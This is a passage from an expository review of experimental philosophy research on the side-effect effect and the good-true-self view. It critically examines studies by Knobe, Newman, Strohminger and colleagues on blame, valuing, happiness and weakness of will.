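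Researchers can detect these problems by asking readers of every version what they think the character wants, whether he regrets the act, and whether they found the story believable. The second experiment of 2003 included no such questions, so it is unclear how readers understood the added sentence.

### A disputed cancellation

The wording of a cancelling sentence can also change how people understand the question they are answering. Researchers have argued about this in discussing a story Joshua Knobe published in 2003. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money, and the company goes ahead. Most people agree that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme will help the environment instead, and the chairman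 is just as indifferent, most people disagree that he helped it intentionally. People call foreseen bad side effects intentional more often than foreseen good ones, a pattern known as the side-effect effect.

One explanation is that people mean what they say, and their concept of an intentional act depends partly on whether the result is good or bad. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed instead that people are trying to condemn the chairman. Denying that he harmed the environment intentionally would sound like an excuse, so people say he did even though they don't believe it. If this is right, giving them another way to condemn him should cancel the effect.

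Earlier attempts to cancel the side-effect effect had failed. Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, claimed to have succeeded by allowing people to express stronger condemnation. One group read about the harmful programme and rated a long statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. A second group read about the same programme and rated only a short statement that he did not intentionally harm the environment. A third read about the helpful programme and rated a short statement that he did not intentionally help it. Agreement with the long statement was about as high as the third group's agreement that he did not intentionally help. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the side-effect effect disappears once people can blame the chairman in other words.

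This conclusion assumes that people who agree with the long statement also agree with its first part. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested that assumption in three studies of the harmful programme.

In the first study, 67 people ranked four statements, which covered every combination of whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and whether he deserved blame. People could therefore condemn him without calling the harm intentional. Yet 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame, and only 21% ranked first the statement that he deserved blame but did not harm it intentionally.

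In the second study, 50 people rated all four statements and 200 others rated one each. If people had called the harm intentional only to express blame, those who saw all four statements should have been less inclined to call it intentional. But the ratings barely differed between the two groups. Oddly, half of those who saw all four agreed both with the blaming statement that affirmed intention and with the one that denied it.

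The third study asked about blame and intention separately. Fifty-four people first rated whether the chairman was responsible and deserved blame, and then whether he harmed the environment intentionally. They still tended to agree that the harm was intentional, and no one said he deserved blame while denying that he caused the harm intentionally.

The participants selected themselves by responding to advertisements for a free personality test, but this is unlikely to have produced the same result in three different designs. The third study is particularly convincing because it contains no complicated sentence that people could interpret in different ways. Together, the studies make it likely that the long statement itself produced the apparent cancellation.

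Sytsma and colleagues disagree among themselves about why people accepted that statement. One possibility is that "but" introduced a stronger description. Someone who says that Jane didn't make dinner but prepared a feast isn't denying that she cooked. Another is that the contrast with "knowingly" made people read "intentionally" more narrowly, as doing something because one aims at it. The chairman did not aim to harm the environment, so people could deny that he harmed it intentionally in this sense and still think he did so in a wider one. Either way, people who rated the long statement were answering a different question from those who rated the short one. Pizarro and colleagues avoided this problem in Jack's case by changing the story and asking the same questions about praise and blame each time.

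Some researchers doubt that more surveys of this kind can settle what people mean by "intentionally". *The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a search of a large collection of American English for the word, which occurs 7,511 times. Fewer than 10% of the contexts were positive, and the adjective it most often modified was "misleading". The abstract suggests that "intentionally" may have taken on a negative tone or even a partly negative meaning, so that "intentionally helped" sounds wrong to people whatever they think the chairman intended. But the word would appear mostly in negative contexts even if its meaning were neutral, because people have more reason to ask whether someone meant to do harm than whether someone meant to help.

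## The view that people assume a good true self

On the good-true-self view, people believe that everyone has a self deep down that draws them towards what is good, by the standards of whoever is judging. Readers may therefore think that Jack's sympathy reflects who he really is but his rage does not, and so praise him fully for the gift and blame him less for the window. They can do this without assuming anything about whether he approves of his anger.

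Joshua Knobe, George Newman, Paul Bloom, Julian De Freitas and Nina Strohminger developed this view. In three studies for *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. When a deadbeat father became a loving one, for instance, people said his true self was responsible, but they attributed the opposite change to the surface of his personality. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), a replication of two of these studies, also found that people rate the true selves of others as far more good than bad. De Freitas and colleagues found the same belief in several countries.

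### What people mean by a true self

People use the concept of a true self when they talk about "being true to yourself" or about who someone is "deep down". In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman distinguish it from the self in general, which includes everything about a person, good or bad. In the musical *Grease*, Sandy swaps her wholesome manner for leather clothes and a seductive act. Her new manner is part of her self in general, but she is performing for her friends, and audiences don't think the performance shows who she really is. When Scrooge turns from a miser into a generous man in *A Christmas Carol*, readers tend to think he has found his true nature.

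Because of this distinction, people can judge the same person both harshly and charitably. Decades of research have found that people weigh others' faults more heavily than their virtues, and readily attribute bad behaviour to character even when circumstances explain it. But they can accept that a cruel wish came from Jack alone and still deny that it reflects who he really is.

Strohminger and colleagues make two separate claims about what people put in the true self. The first is that moral traits matter more than other traits. In an experiment by Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, people read that a man called Jim had lost his memories, his desires, his perceptual abilities or his conscience after a car accident. They tended to agree that he was still Jim unless he had lost his conscience. Strohminger and Nichols also found that families of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly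 damages moral capacities, saw a deeper change in the patient than families of patients with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory.

The other claim is that people expect the true self to be morally good. This doesn't follow from the importance of moral traits, since people could see cruelty as someone's most fundamental trait.

Neither claim implies that true selves exist. The psychologist Carl Rogers thought they did, but Sartre and Foucault rejected the idea. Strohminger and colleagues side with the sceptics and call the true self "a hopeful phantasm", because what people place in it depends on their own values, and because people still believe it is good when all the available evidence points the other way.

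### Reason, feeling and goodness

Philosophers and novelists had already offered two simpler accounts of where the true self lies. A tradition from Aristotle to Frankfurt places it in reflection. If a man reflects on his temper and concludes that it is wrong, his conclusion shows who he is, and his temper is something that happens to him. Writers such as André Gide placed the true self in the urges and emotions that come out when a person stops reflecting, so on their account Jack reveals himself most when he is too angry to think.

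These accounts contradict each other, but on either of them an observer can identify the true self without making a moral judgement, just by knowing whether an act came from reflection or emotion. Newman and colleagues, in the paper that also repeated the experiment about Jack, argue that ordinary people don't consistently follow either account. They propose that, other things being equal, people assign to the true self whichever beliefs, desires and emotions they themselves consider morally good.

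Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested this proposal against both older accounts with two stories about a man named Mark. In one, he is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is morally wrong and teaches a seminar on resisting same-sex attraction. He is attracted to other men and openly describes this as part of his own struggle. In the other, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. He teaches a seminar on overcoming negative feelings about people attracted to the same sex, and has such feelings himself.

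Both versions of Mark believe one thing, feel another, and try to resist the feeling. If people equate the true self with reflection, they should choose his belief in both stories, or his feelings in both if they equate it with emotion. Faraci and Shoemaker report the percentages for the two main answers, and the remainder is calculated by subtraction.

| Readers | Story | Only his feelings are his true self | Both his feelings and his beliefs are | Other answers |
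|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Christian attracted to men | 57% | about 30% | about 13% |
| Liberals | Humanist with negative feelings | 38% | 43% | about 19% |
| Conservatives | Christian attracted to men | about 26% | about 42% | about 32% |
| Conservatives | Humanist with negative feelings | 68% | about 20% | about 12% |

Liberals were more likely to see only Mark's feelings as his true self in the story where he was attracted to men, and conservatives in the story where he had negative feelings about same-sex couples. The difference between the stories was about twice as large for conservatives.

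This reversal matters because the stories differ in more than their moral content. Sexual attraction may be a stronger and more lasting feeling than distaste, and an evangelical may be under more pressure to believe what he does. If only liberals had taken part, either difference could have explained why the attraction seemed more truly Mark's. But conservatives read the same words and their answers moved in the opposite direction, so something about the readers must have affected the results.

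Moral values are the obvious possible explanation, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to be liberal or conservative, and the two groups may also disagree about facts. For example, someone who thinks that people are born gay has a reason to see same-sex attraction as part of a person's true self, whatever they think about its morality.

These figures also give some support to the older account based on emotion. The first two columns together show that between about 68% and 88% of each group counted Mark's feelings as at least part of his true self. Even among liberals, about 81% counted his negative feelings about same-sex couples. Readers apparently started with a preference for feelings, which their values then strengthened or weakened. Strohminger and colleagues overstate the result when they write that conservatives don't think homosexual urges belong to the true self.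 About two-thirds of conservatives thought Mark's did, although most of those thought his belief did too.

The many people who answered "both" are also a problem for the idea that the true self is always on one side. Knobe had earlier written an essay about Mark Pierpont, a real man whose situation was much like that of the Christian in the story. *The True Self* (2011), a blog post on The Dish, collected reactions to the essay. In one of them, the writer Noah Millman replied that from Pierpont's own perspective the real him was surely "the one in conflict". Strohminger and colleagues accept that people sometimes see competing impulses, including bad ones, within a true self.

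### Maria's happiness

Each story about Mark contains a belief and a feeling that conflict, so readers only have to decide which is deeper. The good-true-self view also includes the bolder claim that people imagine a pull towards the good even when a story contains no sign of one. An experiment on happiness by Newman and colleagues comes closer to testing that claim.

Psychologists largely agree that happy people have many positive emotions and few negative ones, and are satisfied with their lives. By this definition, a bad person can be as happy as a good one. Earlier studies by Jonathan Phillips and others found that ordinary people are less willing to call someone happy if that person lives a bad life. Newman and colleagues repeated one of these studies with 161 adults recruited online.

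Each participant read one of eight stories. In one, Maria is a mother who spends her days looking after her three children and still makes time for her old friends. In another, she wants to live like a celebrity in Los Angeles. She spends her nights drinking with famous people and is no longer honest or kind to her old friends unless they know someone famous. Both stories describe her emotions in the same words. She feels good almost every day, very rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied whenever she thinks about her life. The other pairs contrast a nurse who helps patients with one who poisons them, a janitor who assists disabled students with one who steals from students, and a man who cares for his niece with one who molests her.

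Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy. The average was 6.25 for good lives and 5.21 for bad ones (F = 24.84, p < .001). Since 5.21 is well above the midpoint of 4, most people didn't deny that the bad characters were happy, but they were less sure of it and disagreed with one another more.

On a later page, participants rated whether the character was living the kind of life she should, and whether "deep down" she felt very differently about her life from how she felt on the surface. Agreement that she felt differently averaged 5.35 for the bad lives and 3.93 for the good ones. Newman and colleagues used mediation analysis to test a chain in which the story affects the moral judgement, which affects beliefs about how the character feels deep down, which in turn affect the rating of her happiness. The 95% confidence interval for the chain's effect,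 meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.17 to 0.95. The total difference in happiness ratings was 1.04, so the chain could account for anything from a small part of the difference to nearly all of it.

The researchers also tested the chain with moral judgements and beliefs about the true self in the opposite order. The interval for this reversed chain ran from −0.01 to 0.05, which includes zero, and they took this as support for their own order. However, the story almost completely determined the moral judgements, which averaged 5.78 for the good lives and 1.59 for the bad ones. This left little for beliefs about the true self to add, so the reversed chain would probably have been weak whichever opinion readers formed first.

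A more serious difficulty is that the question about Maria's deeper feelings is close to the question about her happiness. Readers who are told that she feels wonderful, but still say she isn't happy, have more or less committed themselves to thinking that she feels differently underneath. The question about her deeper feelings also doesn't mention goodness. A reader may suspect that a woman who drinks every night and has dropped her friends is lonely, without thinking that any part of her wants to be kinder.

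### The assassin who wavers

Participants in the experiment on weakness of will were asked directly about the true self. Philosophers have traditionally called an action weak-willed when someone intends one thing, believes it is best, and then does the opposite. A person who resolves to do something terrible and fails to go through with it also fits this description.

Newman and colleagues used stories by Paulo Sousa and Carlos Mauro about John, a professional assassin. In one version, John decides that it would be best to quit and look for a nonviolent job. The next day he is still sure of this, but the money sways him and he kills someone. In the other version, he decides that it would be best to keep killing for money. The next day he is still sure of this, but the feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for other work. A second pair of stories replaced the killing with robbery.

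John abandons his decision in both versions, and most of the 139 participants recognised this. Their agreement that he went against his decision averaged 6.36 out of 9 when he went back to crime and 5.90 when he gave crime up. But their agreement that he showed weakness of will averaged 5.73 in the first case and only 2.74 in the second (F = 103.24, p < .001).

According to Newman and colleagues, people call an action weak-willed if they think it goes against the agent's true self. On this view, John is weak when he breaks his decision to quit, because that decision expresses his true self. He is not weak when he breaks his decision to go on killing, because that decision does not express it. The mediation analysis supports this view only weakly. The confidence interval for the effect that ran through beliefs about the true self was 0.03 to 0.44. The difference it had to explain was almost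 3 points, so even an effect of 0.44 would account for only about 15% of it.

The ratings of John's true self also fit the view poorly. If the view were right, readers should have agreed that he went against his true self when he killed or robbed someone, particularly as he had just resolved to stop. Their average agreement was 3.42 on the nine-point scale. This was reliably higher than the 2.67 for readers of the versions in which he reformed (p = .02), but both averages were on the side of disagreement. Perhaps readers judged John more by his career than by his one good resolution.

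Something else must account for most of the difference in perceived weakness. The word "weakness" is a criticism, and readers may not have wanted to criticise a man for refusing to kill. Adams and Steadman similarly explained the answers about the chairman and the environment as attempts to blame him. Another possibility is that people reserve the word for giving in to temptation in the ordinary sense, which includes the temptation of money but not a feeling that killing is wrong.

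### One explanation for several findings

Moral judgements affect whether people think that someone is happy, shows weakness of will, or values something they feel drawn to. They also affect how much people think an overwhelming emotion reduces blame or praise. Researchers had been studying these four patterns separately, but Newman and colleagues argue that they all result from one belief, that people are good deep down. They expect that many other effects of moral judgement have the same cause, and suggest looking at judgements about freedom, knowledge and causation.

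A single cause would be a simpler explanation than four unrelated ones, and the way the researchers tested it makes it more credible. They reused stories from earlier studies that were not about the true self and analysed each experiment in much the same way, which left them less room to write stories or choose statistics that would favour their hypothesis. However, Knobe had worked on the earlier studies of valuing and happiness.

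Newman and colleagues had more freedom in how they measured beliefs about the true self. They asked whether Maria felt differently deep down, whether John had gone against his true self, and whether Jack's action reflected his. A person could easily agree with one of these statements and not with another. The belief also accounted for very different shares of the effects, possibly most of the difference in happiness but at most a small part of the difference in weakness of will. It may contribute to all four patterns without being the main cause of each. Mediation analysis cannot show whether it is a cause at all, so they also ran an experiment in which they told readers what the character was like deep down.

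Newman and colleagues are more cautious about the side-effect effect, although it looks similar. Chandra Sripada and Sara Konrath had found that people call the chairman's harm to the environment intentional partly because they think he is against the environment. Newman and colleagues point out that this concerns his general attitudes. People may think the chairman is hostile to the environment and still believe that his true self is better.

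### What a physics paper is really about

Newman and colleagues considered two reasons why people might expect true selves to be good. People may have a special bias in favour of human beings. Young children, for example, expect bad traits to improve with age, and some even expect a missing finger to grow back. Alternatively, the belief may come from psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden essence that makes them what they are. If people see essences as good, they should also see the essences of nonhuman things as good. Knobe later gave two examples. Someone who finds one valuable idea in an otherwise pointless academic paper tends to regard that idea as the paper's essence, and people asked what the United States is "really all about" tend to think of what is good about it.

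Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* describes a study in which Kevin Tobia told participants about Phineas, a kind railroad worker who enjoys helping others. An explosion drives an iron spike into his head, and the man who survives is cruel and enjoys harming others. When Tobia asked whether this man was still Phineas, the average answer was near the middle of the scale. Other participants read about a cruel Phineas who became kind, and they tended to say that he was still Phineas.

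Similarity cannot easily explain the difference, because Phineas changes by the same amount in both stories, from kind to cruel in one and from cruel to kind in the other. A belief that Phineas was always good deep down could explain it, since becoming cruel would then take him away from who he is, while becoming kind would bring him closer to it.

De Freitas, Tobia, Newman and Knobe then tried the same comparison with a physics paper called "Atom Dynamics", which loses some sections and gains new ones in a revision. Participants who read that the revision removed everything good about the paper were more inclined to say that the result was no longer really "Atom Dynamics" than those who read that it removed everything bad. The researchers found the same pattern for a university, a nation, a conference and a rock band.

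These experiments concern the essence of one particular thing, such as Phineas or a single paper, while other research concerns what it takes to belong to a category. Knobe describes a physics professor who runs experiments and publishes papers but doesn't care about the truth, and who clings to a theory against all the evidence. People agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but also that, considering what it really means to be a scientist, she is not one at all. They accept both statements even when they read them one after the other. Philosophers and psychologists call categories like this dual character concepts, because people apply them by two standards, one based on ordinary features and the other on the values that the category stands for. "Friend" and "poem" are also dual character concepts, but "second cousin" is not, since it makes no sense to say that someone is clearly a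 second cousin but, considering what that really means, not a second cousin at all.

Knobe argues that people judge Phineas by the same two standards. The man after the accident is plainly still Phineas, and nobody would refuse him access to Phineas's bank account. When people say he is not really Phineas, they mean that he no longer lives up to what Phineas was about. A person or thing can lack its own essence in this sense. Nothing is more similar to present-day science than present-day science itself, but a reformed science could come closer to what science is about. In the same way, Scrooge can become more truly himself by changing completely.

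Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Tobia found some evidence that these judgements are separate from ordinary questions of identity. In their study, a woman called Robin signs a document refusing resuscitation in certain conditions, and dementia later changes her character. Participants were equally willing to apply her instructions whether she had lost her good traits or her bad ones. If they had literally thought that Robin was replaced when she lost her good traits, they should have been less willing in that case.

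### Whether it is one general habit

Strohminger and colleagues think that the results for papers and conferences count against explanations based on wishful thinking. People may find it comforting to believe that their neighbours are good deep down, but it is hard to see why anyone would need to believe this about conferences. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of the research, one commentator suggested that the belief protects people's own reputations, and another compared it to the tendency to overrate one's own abilities. Strohminger replied that people see the true selves of others as good too. This counts against self-flattery as an explanation, but people might also want to believe that others are good, for instance in order to trust them. The evidence about conferences is stronger because it counts against both motives.

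A general way of thinking about essences therefore likely contributes to the belief in good true selves, but it is less clear whether it accounts for the whole belief. People might apply this general habit to everything and also have a bias in favour of human beings. Finding the same direction of effect for Phineas and for "Atom Dynamics" does not rule this out. Also, asking whether a paper is still the same paper after a revision is not quite the same as asking what it was really about, and removing a paper's good sections may remove most of its physics as well as its merit.

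What counts as good also depends on the kind of thing being judged. A physics paper is good if its arguments and results are good, and a band is good if its music is. People admire kindness to animals, but it doesn't make anyone more truly a scientist. For human beings, the relevant goodness is mainly moral, and Strohminger and colleagues admit that they don't know why. They suggest that people may regard morality as the purpose of a human being, or may pay special attention to moral traits because social life depends on them.

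If purpose is the explanation, people look for what is good by the standards of a particular kind of thing, not for whatever they approve of. The two possibilities would lead to different judgments about kinds of things whose purpose most people condemn. Suppose a gang of extortionists stops threatening shopkeepers and starts delivering their groceries. If people always find the essence of a thing in what is good about it, they should say the gang has become more truly itself. They should instead say it is hardly the same gang if they look for its purpose.

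## Whether second-order desires or goodness does the work

Readers blame Jack less for smashing the car window in a rage than for smashing it calmly. According to Pizarro and colleagues, this is because readers assume he rejects his rage. On the good-true-self view, readers blame him less because they think rage is bad, and a bad impulse seems foreign to who Jack really is, whatever he thinks of it himself.

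Most everyday cases fit both explanations, because people usually reject the impulses that others consider bad and welcome the ones that others consider good. The explanations make different predictions only when someone rejects a good impulse or welcomes a bad one.

| The agent acts on | If his second-order desires matter | If only the goodness of the impulse matters |
|---|---|---|
| a good impulse that he welcomes | full praise | full praise |
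| a good impulse that he rejects | less praise | full praise |
| a bad impulse that he welcomes | full blame | less blame |
| a bad impulse that he rejects | less blame | less blame |

In a 2003 study, readers gave less praise to the helper who rejected his own sympathy, as we would expect if second-order desires matter. A story about Jim, who also rejects a good impulse, seems to support the opposite conclusion.

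### Jim's unwanted pull towards equality

Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder used Jim's story in *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009), a study of when people say someone values a thing rather than merely wants it. Newman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes feels an urge to scream. She values fairness, but it would be wrong to say she values screaming. David Lewis held that a person values something only if she has a second-order desire for it. Michael Smith held that she must believe it is good. On both accounts, what people value depends on what they approve of when they reflect.

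In one version of the story, Jim lives in a culture where most people are extremely racist, and he thinks they are more or less right. Sometimes he feels pulled the other way and ends up fostering racial equality. He wishes he could stop feeling this pull and just advance the interests of his own race. Knobe and Roedder based him loosely on Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. In the reverse version, Jim's culture believes in racial equality and so does he, but he sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and wishes he could stop feeling it.

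Both versions state Jim's second-order desire outright. He rejects the pull he feels, which is toward equality in one version and discrimination in the other. If valuing something requires a second-order desire to want it, he values neither. But Knobe and Roedder found that people tended to say he did value equality and did not value discrimination.

Newman and colleagues repeated the study with 54 students, who each read one version. The students rated a statement such as "Despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values racial equality" from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). They agreed more when the statement was about equality (average 4.41) than when it was about discrimination (average 6.63; t = 4.11, p < .001).

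The difference is large, but the students were roughly undecided about whether Jim values equality. Their average answer was 4.41, and with about 27 students per version, the margin of error is almost 0.9, so the true average could lie on either side of the midpoint of 5. They clearly disagreed that Jim values discrimination, with an average of 6.63.

Participants also rated what was drawing Jim towards equality or discrimination. Their ratings for his feelings and his beliefs barely differed between the two stories. The ratings for his true self did differ, averaging 4.07 for equality and 5.63 for discrimination (p = .007). In a mediation analysis, only the true-self ratings accounted for part of the difference in valuing. The 95% confidence interval for this part ran from 0.12 to 1.64 points, out of a total difference of 2.22.

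The similar belief ratings make it less likely that readers refused to accept that Jim was a racist. But Newman and colleagues didn't ask whether readers accepted his wish to be rid of the pull. A charitable reader might explain why Jim keeps acting against his racism by supposing that part of him is glad to, which would credit him with a good second-order desire that the story denies him. Readers may also look past what Jim consciously thinks because the statement about valuing begins by setting his beliefs aside and then refers to what he "actually" values.

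### Praising and valuing

Second-order desires and goodness can both matter, even though the results for Jim and the reluctant helper seem to conflict, because the researchers varied different things. Pizarro and colleagues kept the good impulse the same and changed whether the story mentioned that the helper rejected it, so their comparison can show that second-order desires matter. Knobe and Roedder can show that goodness matters because they changed whether Jim's impulse was good while keeping his attitude the same.

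To find out whether Jim's wish makes any difference, researchers would need a version of the story in which he feels a pull towards equality and is glad of it. If readers agreed more strongly that this Jim values equality, that would suggest that his second-order desire matters as well as the goodness of the pull. The average of 4.41 is close enough to the midpoint that agreement could be much stronger.

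The two groups of researchers also asked different questions. A reader can think that Jim values equality but give him little credit for it, since he would stop promoting it if he could. Pizarro and colleagues didn't ask whether the reluctant helper valued generosity, and Newman and colleagues didn't ask whether Jim deserved praise, so it is unclear how much of the apparent conflict comes from the wording of the questions.

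In the 2003 results, blame was clearly stronger than praise only in the stories where the characters would rather not have had their impulses. The assumption of goodness alone doesn't easily explain this either. If readers had seen the helper's sympathy as truly his and the wrongdoer's anger as foreign to him, praise should have weakened less than blame.

### Measuring both beliefs at once

Newman and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly when they repeated the experiment about Jack and similar characters with 327 adults. After answering the questions about blame and praise, participants rated how far the action reflected the character's true self, "the person he really is deep down", and how much the character wanted to have the impulse. All answers are on nine-point scales, and higher numbers in the last column mean more blame for bad acts or more praise for good ones.

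| Story | Reflects his true self | Wanted the impulse | Blame or praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad act, deliberate | 7.11 | 6.18 | 7.93 |
| Bad act, impulsive | 6.11 | 4.81 | 7.24 |
| Good act, deliberate | 7.18 | 6.76 | 6.96 |
| Good act, impulsive | 7.14 | 5.53 | 6.66 |
| p value for the difference between the two drops | .02 | .72 | .08 |

A belief that explains why impulsiveness lowers blame more than praise should change more for bad acts than for good ones. True-self ratings did, dropping by 1.00 for bad acts and 0.04 for good ones. Ratings of second-order desires dropped almost as much for good acts (1.23) as for bad ones (1.37).

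Readers thought the impulsive helper wanted his impulse much less than the deliberate helper did, but they praised him only slightly less. This counts against Pizarro and colleagues' explanation, which relies on second-order desires. The mediation analysis also counts against it, since the confidence interval for the effect through second-order desires included zero (−0.01 to 0.02), while the interval for true-self ratings did not (−0.09 to −0.01).

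The evidence is weaker than the contrast between .02 and .72 suggests. The effect that either belief was supposed to explain was itself uncertain, with a p value of .08. The p value of .72 also doesn't rule out a difference between the drops for second-order desires. The observed difference was 0.14, and the p value implies a margin of error of about 0.8 in either direction, so the true difference could be nearly as large as the 0.96 observed for the true self. Newman and colleagues report no test of whether the two patterns differed.

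Pizarro and colleagues (2003) had found the opposite in their third experiment, where ratings of second-order desires showed the asymmetry strongly (F = 21.94, p < .001). But one of their three questions was about what the character "really" wanted, so the measure may have partly captured beliefs about the true self, and those beliefs could have produced the asymmetry.

The single question that Newman and colleagues kept is also ambiguous for deliberate acts. They asked, for example, how much Bob wanted to have an impulse to give an elderly lady an extra $50. In the deliberate version Bob acts on no particular impulse, so readers had to decide what the question meant. Some may have rated how much Bob wanted to give her the money, which is a first-order desire. That would explain why deliberate acts scored well above impulsive ones whether they were good or bad.

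The true-self ratings don't fully support the good-true-self view either. Newman and colleagues conclude that readers see an angry man's emotions as outside his true self. But impulsive bad acts averaged 6.11, above the scale's midpoint of 5, so readers tended to agree that smashing the window in anger reflected who Jack really is, though less than when he did it calmly. They also rated deliberate bad acts as reflecting the true self about as much as good acts did, with averages of 7.11 and 7.18. If people believed that everyone is good deep down, they should have seen calm vandalism as foreign to Jack's true self.

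### Telling people what someone is like deep down

Measuring beliefs can't show that they cause anything, so Newman and colleagues tried to change them. They gave 570 adults a description of a man named John before one of the stories from their earlier experiments. In one description, John sometimes does good things but is "fundamentally evil" and has no compassion. In the other, he sometimes does bad things but is fundamentally good and cares deeply about others.

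Both descriptions mention a confused period in John's twenties, when he abused drugs and alcohol and spent time with people unlike himself. The story that follows is set in this period. In one version, he smashes the car window in a rage. In another, he feels drawn towards discrimination and wishes he didn't. This experiment resembles a cancellation test for the broad assumption that people are good deep down, because one group reads that John isn't.

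Participants who read that John was evil gave higher ratings overall for how much he deserved blame, valued discrimination, was happy living a bad life, or showed weakness of will (F = 8.96, p = .003). Newman and colleagues report each effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each d has a margin of error of roughly 0.33.

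| Judgement | Effect of describing John as evil and not good (d) |
|---|---|
| He is happy | 0.53 |
| He deserves blame | 0.35 |
| He shows weakness of will | 0.16 |
| He values discrimination | 0.10 |

By this estimate, the effect on happiness is clearly reliable, the effect on blame is barely reliable, and the other two could easily be zero. Newman and colleagues found no reliable difference between the four effects (p = .33), and they take the overall result as direct evidence that beliefs about the true self cause these judgements. The effect on happiness rules out one alternative, that people avoid calling bad people "happy" only because it would sound approving. If that were the reason, they should have been especially unwilling to call an evil man happy.

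Describing John as evil had only a small effect on whether people thought he valued discrimination, even though the description concerned his deepest nature. This is a problem for the claim that the true self explains the judgements about Jim, where the difference between the two stories was about 1.1 in the same units. In the story where John is evil, he also wishes to be rid of the pull. The result fits with readers taking that wish as settling what he valued, although the study may also have missed a real but modest effect of the true self.

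Newman and colleagues suggest that the effects were modest because people still believe there is some good in a character they know to be evil. They compare John to Darth Vader, who turns out to have hidden compassion, and to Milton's Satan. But participants seem to have accepted the descriptions of John as evil or good. They rated his true self from 1 (fundamentally evil) to 7 (fundamentally good), and the published averages are 5.82 for the evil John and 1.87 for the good one. The scale or the scores must have been reversed in print, since Newman and colleagues say the ratings came out as expected. With the reversal corrected, the evil John's average is 1.2 points from the evil end of the scale, and the good John's is 0.9 points from the good end. If participants had still believed there was some good in the evil John, they would probably have rated him further from the evil end.

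To work as a cancellation test, the experiment would need a version that doesn't say what John is like deep down. Newman and colleagues compared only two explicit descriptions, one of a John who is good deep down and one of a John who is evil. If people assume by default that John is good, their judgements without any description should match those about the good John and differ from those about the evil one. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about John's deepest nature affect at least some of their judgements, but it doesn't show what they believe when nobody has told them.

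The descriptions also tell readers about more than John's true self. The good John later feels a great deal of remorse about his twenties, and the evil John never feels any. People blame remorseful wrongdoers less, so remorse alone could account for the effect on blame. Readers could also infer second-order desires from the descriptions. A compassionate man who later regrets his behavior probably disliked his temper at the time, while a man with no concern for others probably didn't mind it. Someone who thinks readers excuse only impulses that a person rejects would therefore also expect them to blame the evil John more.

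### Sandra's three conflicts

In his 2024 post on a blog for experimental philosophers, Knobe argued that second-order desires have nothing to do with why people exclude a desire from someone's true self. His argument depends on three versions of a thought experiment about a woman named Sandra.

In the first example, Sandra is addicted to heroin. She desperately wants another hit but wishes she could stop craving it and live a very different life. Many people feel that her craving is not part of her true self. Philosophers have usually explained this by saying that Sandra rejects the craving, and have argued mainly about what rejecting a desire involves. Knobe points out that what she craves is also bad, so we can't tell from this example whether the intuition comes from her rejecting the craving or from its being a craving for something bad.

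He therefore reverses the case. Sandra now has a visceral aversion to heroin, but she wishes she could lose it so that she could fit in with her many friends who use the drug. If rejecting a feeling were enough to exclude it from the true self, her aversion should seem as foreign to her as the craving did. Knobe claims that people tend to see it as part of who she really is. Goodness can explain both intuitions, since in each case people see whatever keeps her away from heroin as part of her true self.

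Knobe then argues that the only fair test of second-order desires uses a desire that readers consider neither good nor bad. In his third version, Sandra is a student choosing between two subjects, A and B. She stays up at night reading about A and writing about it in her journal. Whenever she reflects, she concludes that this is a big mistake, and she wants to lose her desire to study A so that she can focus on B. Knobe says that most people see the desire for A as coming from her true self, although she rejects it. If so, rejecting a desire does not exclude it from the true self and is even associated with including it.

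Knobe says he doesn't know why anyone saw a special connection between reflection and the true self, but he offers a speculative explanation. In everyday life, the urges that people completely reject on reflection are very often bad. Observers may exclude these urges from the true self because they are bad, even though it looks as if they exclude them because the person rejects them.

The reversed case is good evidence that rejection alone isn't enough, but it matches the original less closely than it seems to. The addicted Sandra wants a different life, while the Sandra with the aversion wants to lose it so that she can fit in with her friends, much as Frankfurt's physician wants to feel a craving so that he can understand his patients. Readers may discount this wish because it seems shallow or because they blame peer pressure. Jim's story avoids this problem because he rejects his pull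 towards equality on what he takes to be principle.

The third case isn't neutral either. A and B have no moral content, but a student who stays up late reading about A seems to love it, and many readers think people should study what they love. They might side with A because they consider it better for her. The late nights are also evidence that her interest in A is strong and lasting, whereas nothing suggests that she enjoys B at all. A fairer version would describe equal enthusiasm for both and vary only which interest she wishes she didn't have.

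### Gut feelings and careful thought

Knobe cites no study for the third case, but several experiments have tested the related idea that people find the true self in gut feelings more than in careful thought. *Deciding to be authentic* reports five preregistered experiments that support the proposal that people associate intuitive choices with authenticity and favour intuition for some decisions for that reason. Sam Maglio and Taly Reich, whose research is described in Live Science's *When You Go with Your Gut, You Feel Like You*, found that the more people relied on gut feeling in making a choice, the more they felt it reflected their true self. However, Maglio and Reich studied how people see their own choices, while Sandra's readers are judging someone else's.

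*The Head, Heart, and Soul* is more relevant, because its four experiments with 3,399 American adults compared moral decisions with neutral ones. About 1,200 people took part in the first, which *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* describes in detail. Participants read about a person whose gut and head were in conflict, with one of them favouring an action. Some actions were neutral, such as buying a sandwich or changing suppliers, and others were bad, such as stealing the sandwich or changing to an unethical supplier. Participants then rated whether the person truly preferred to take the action.

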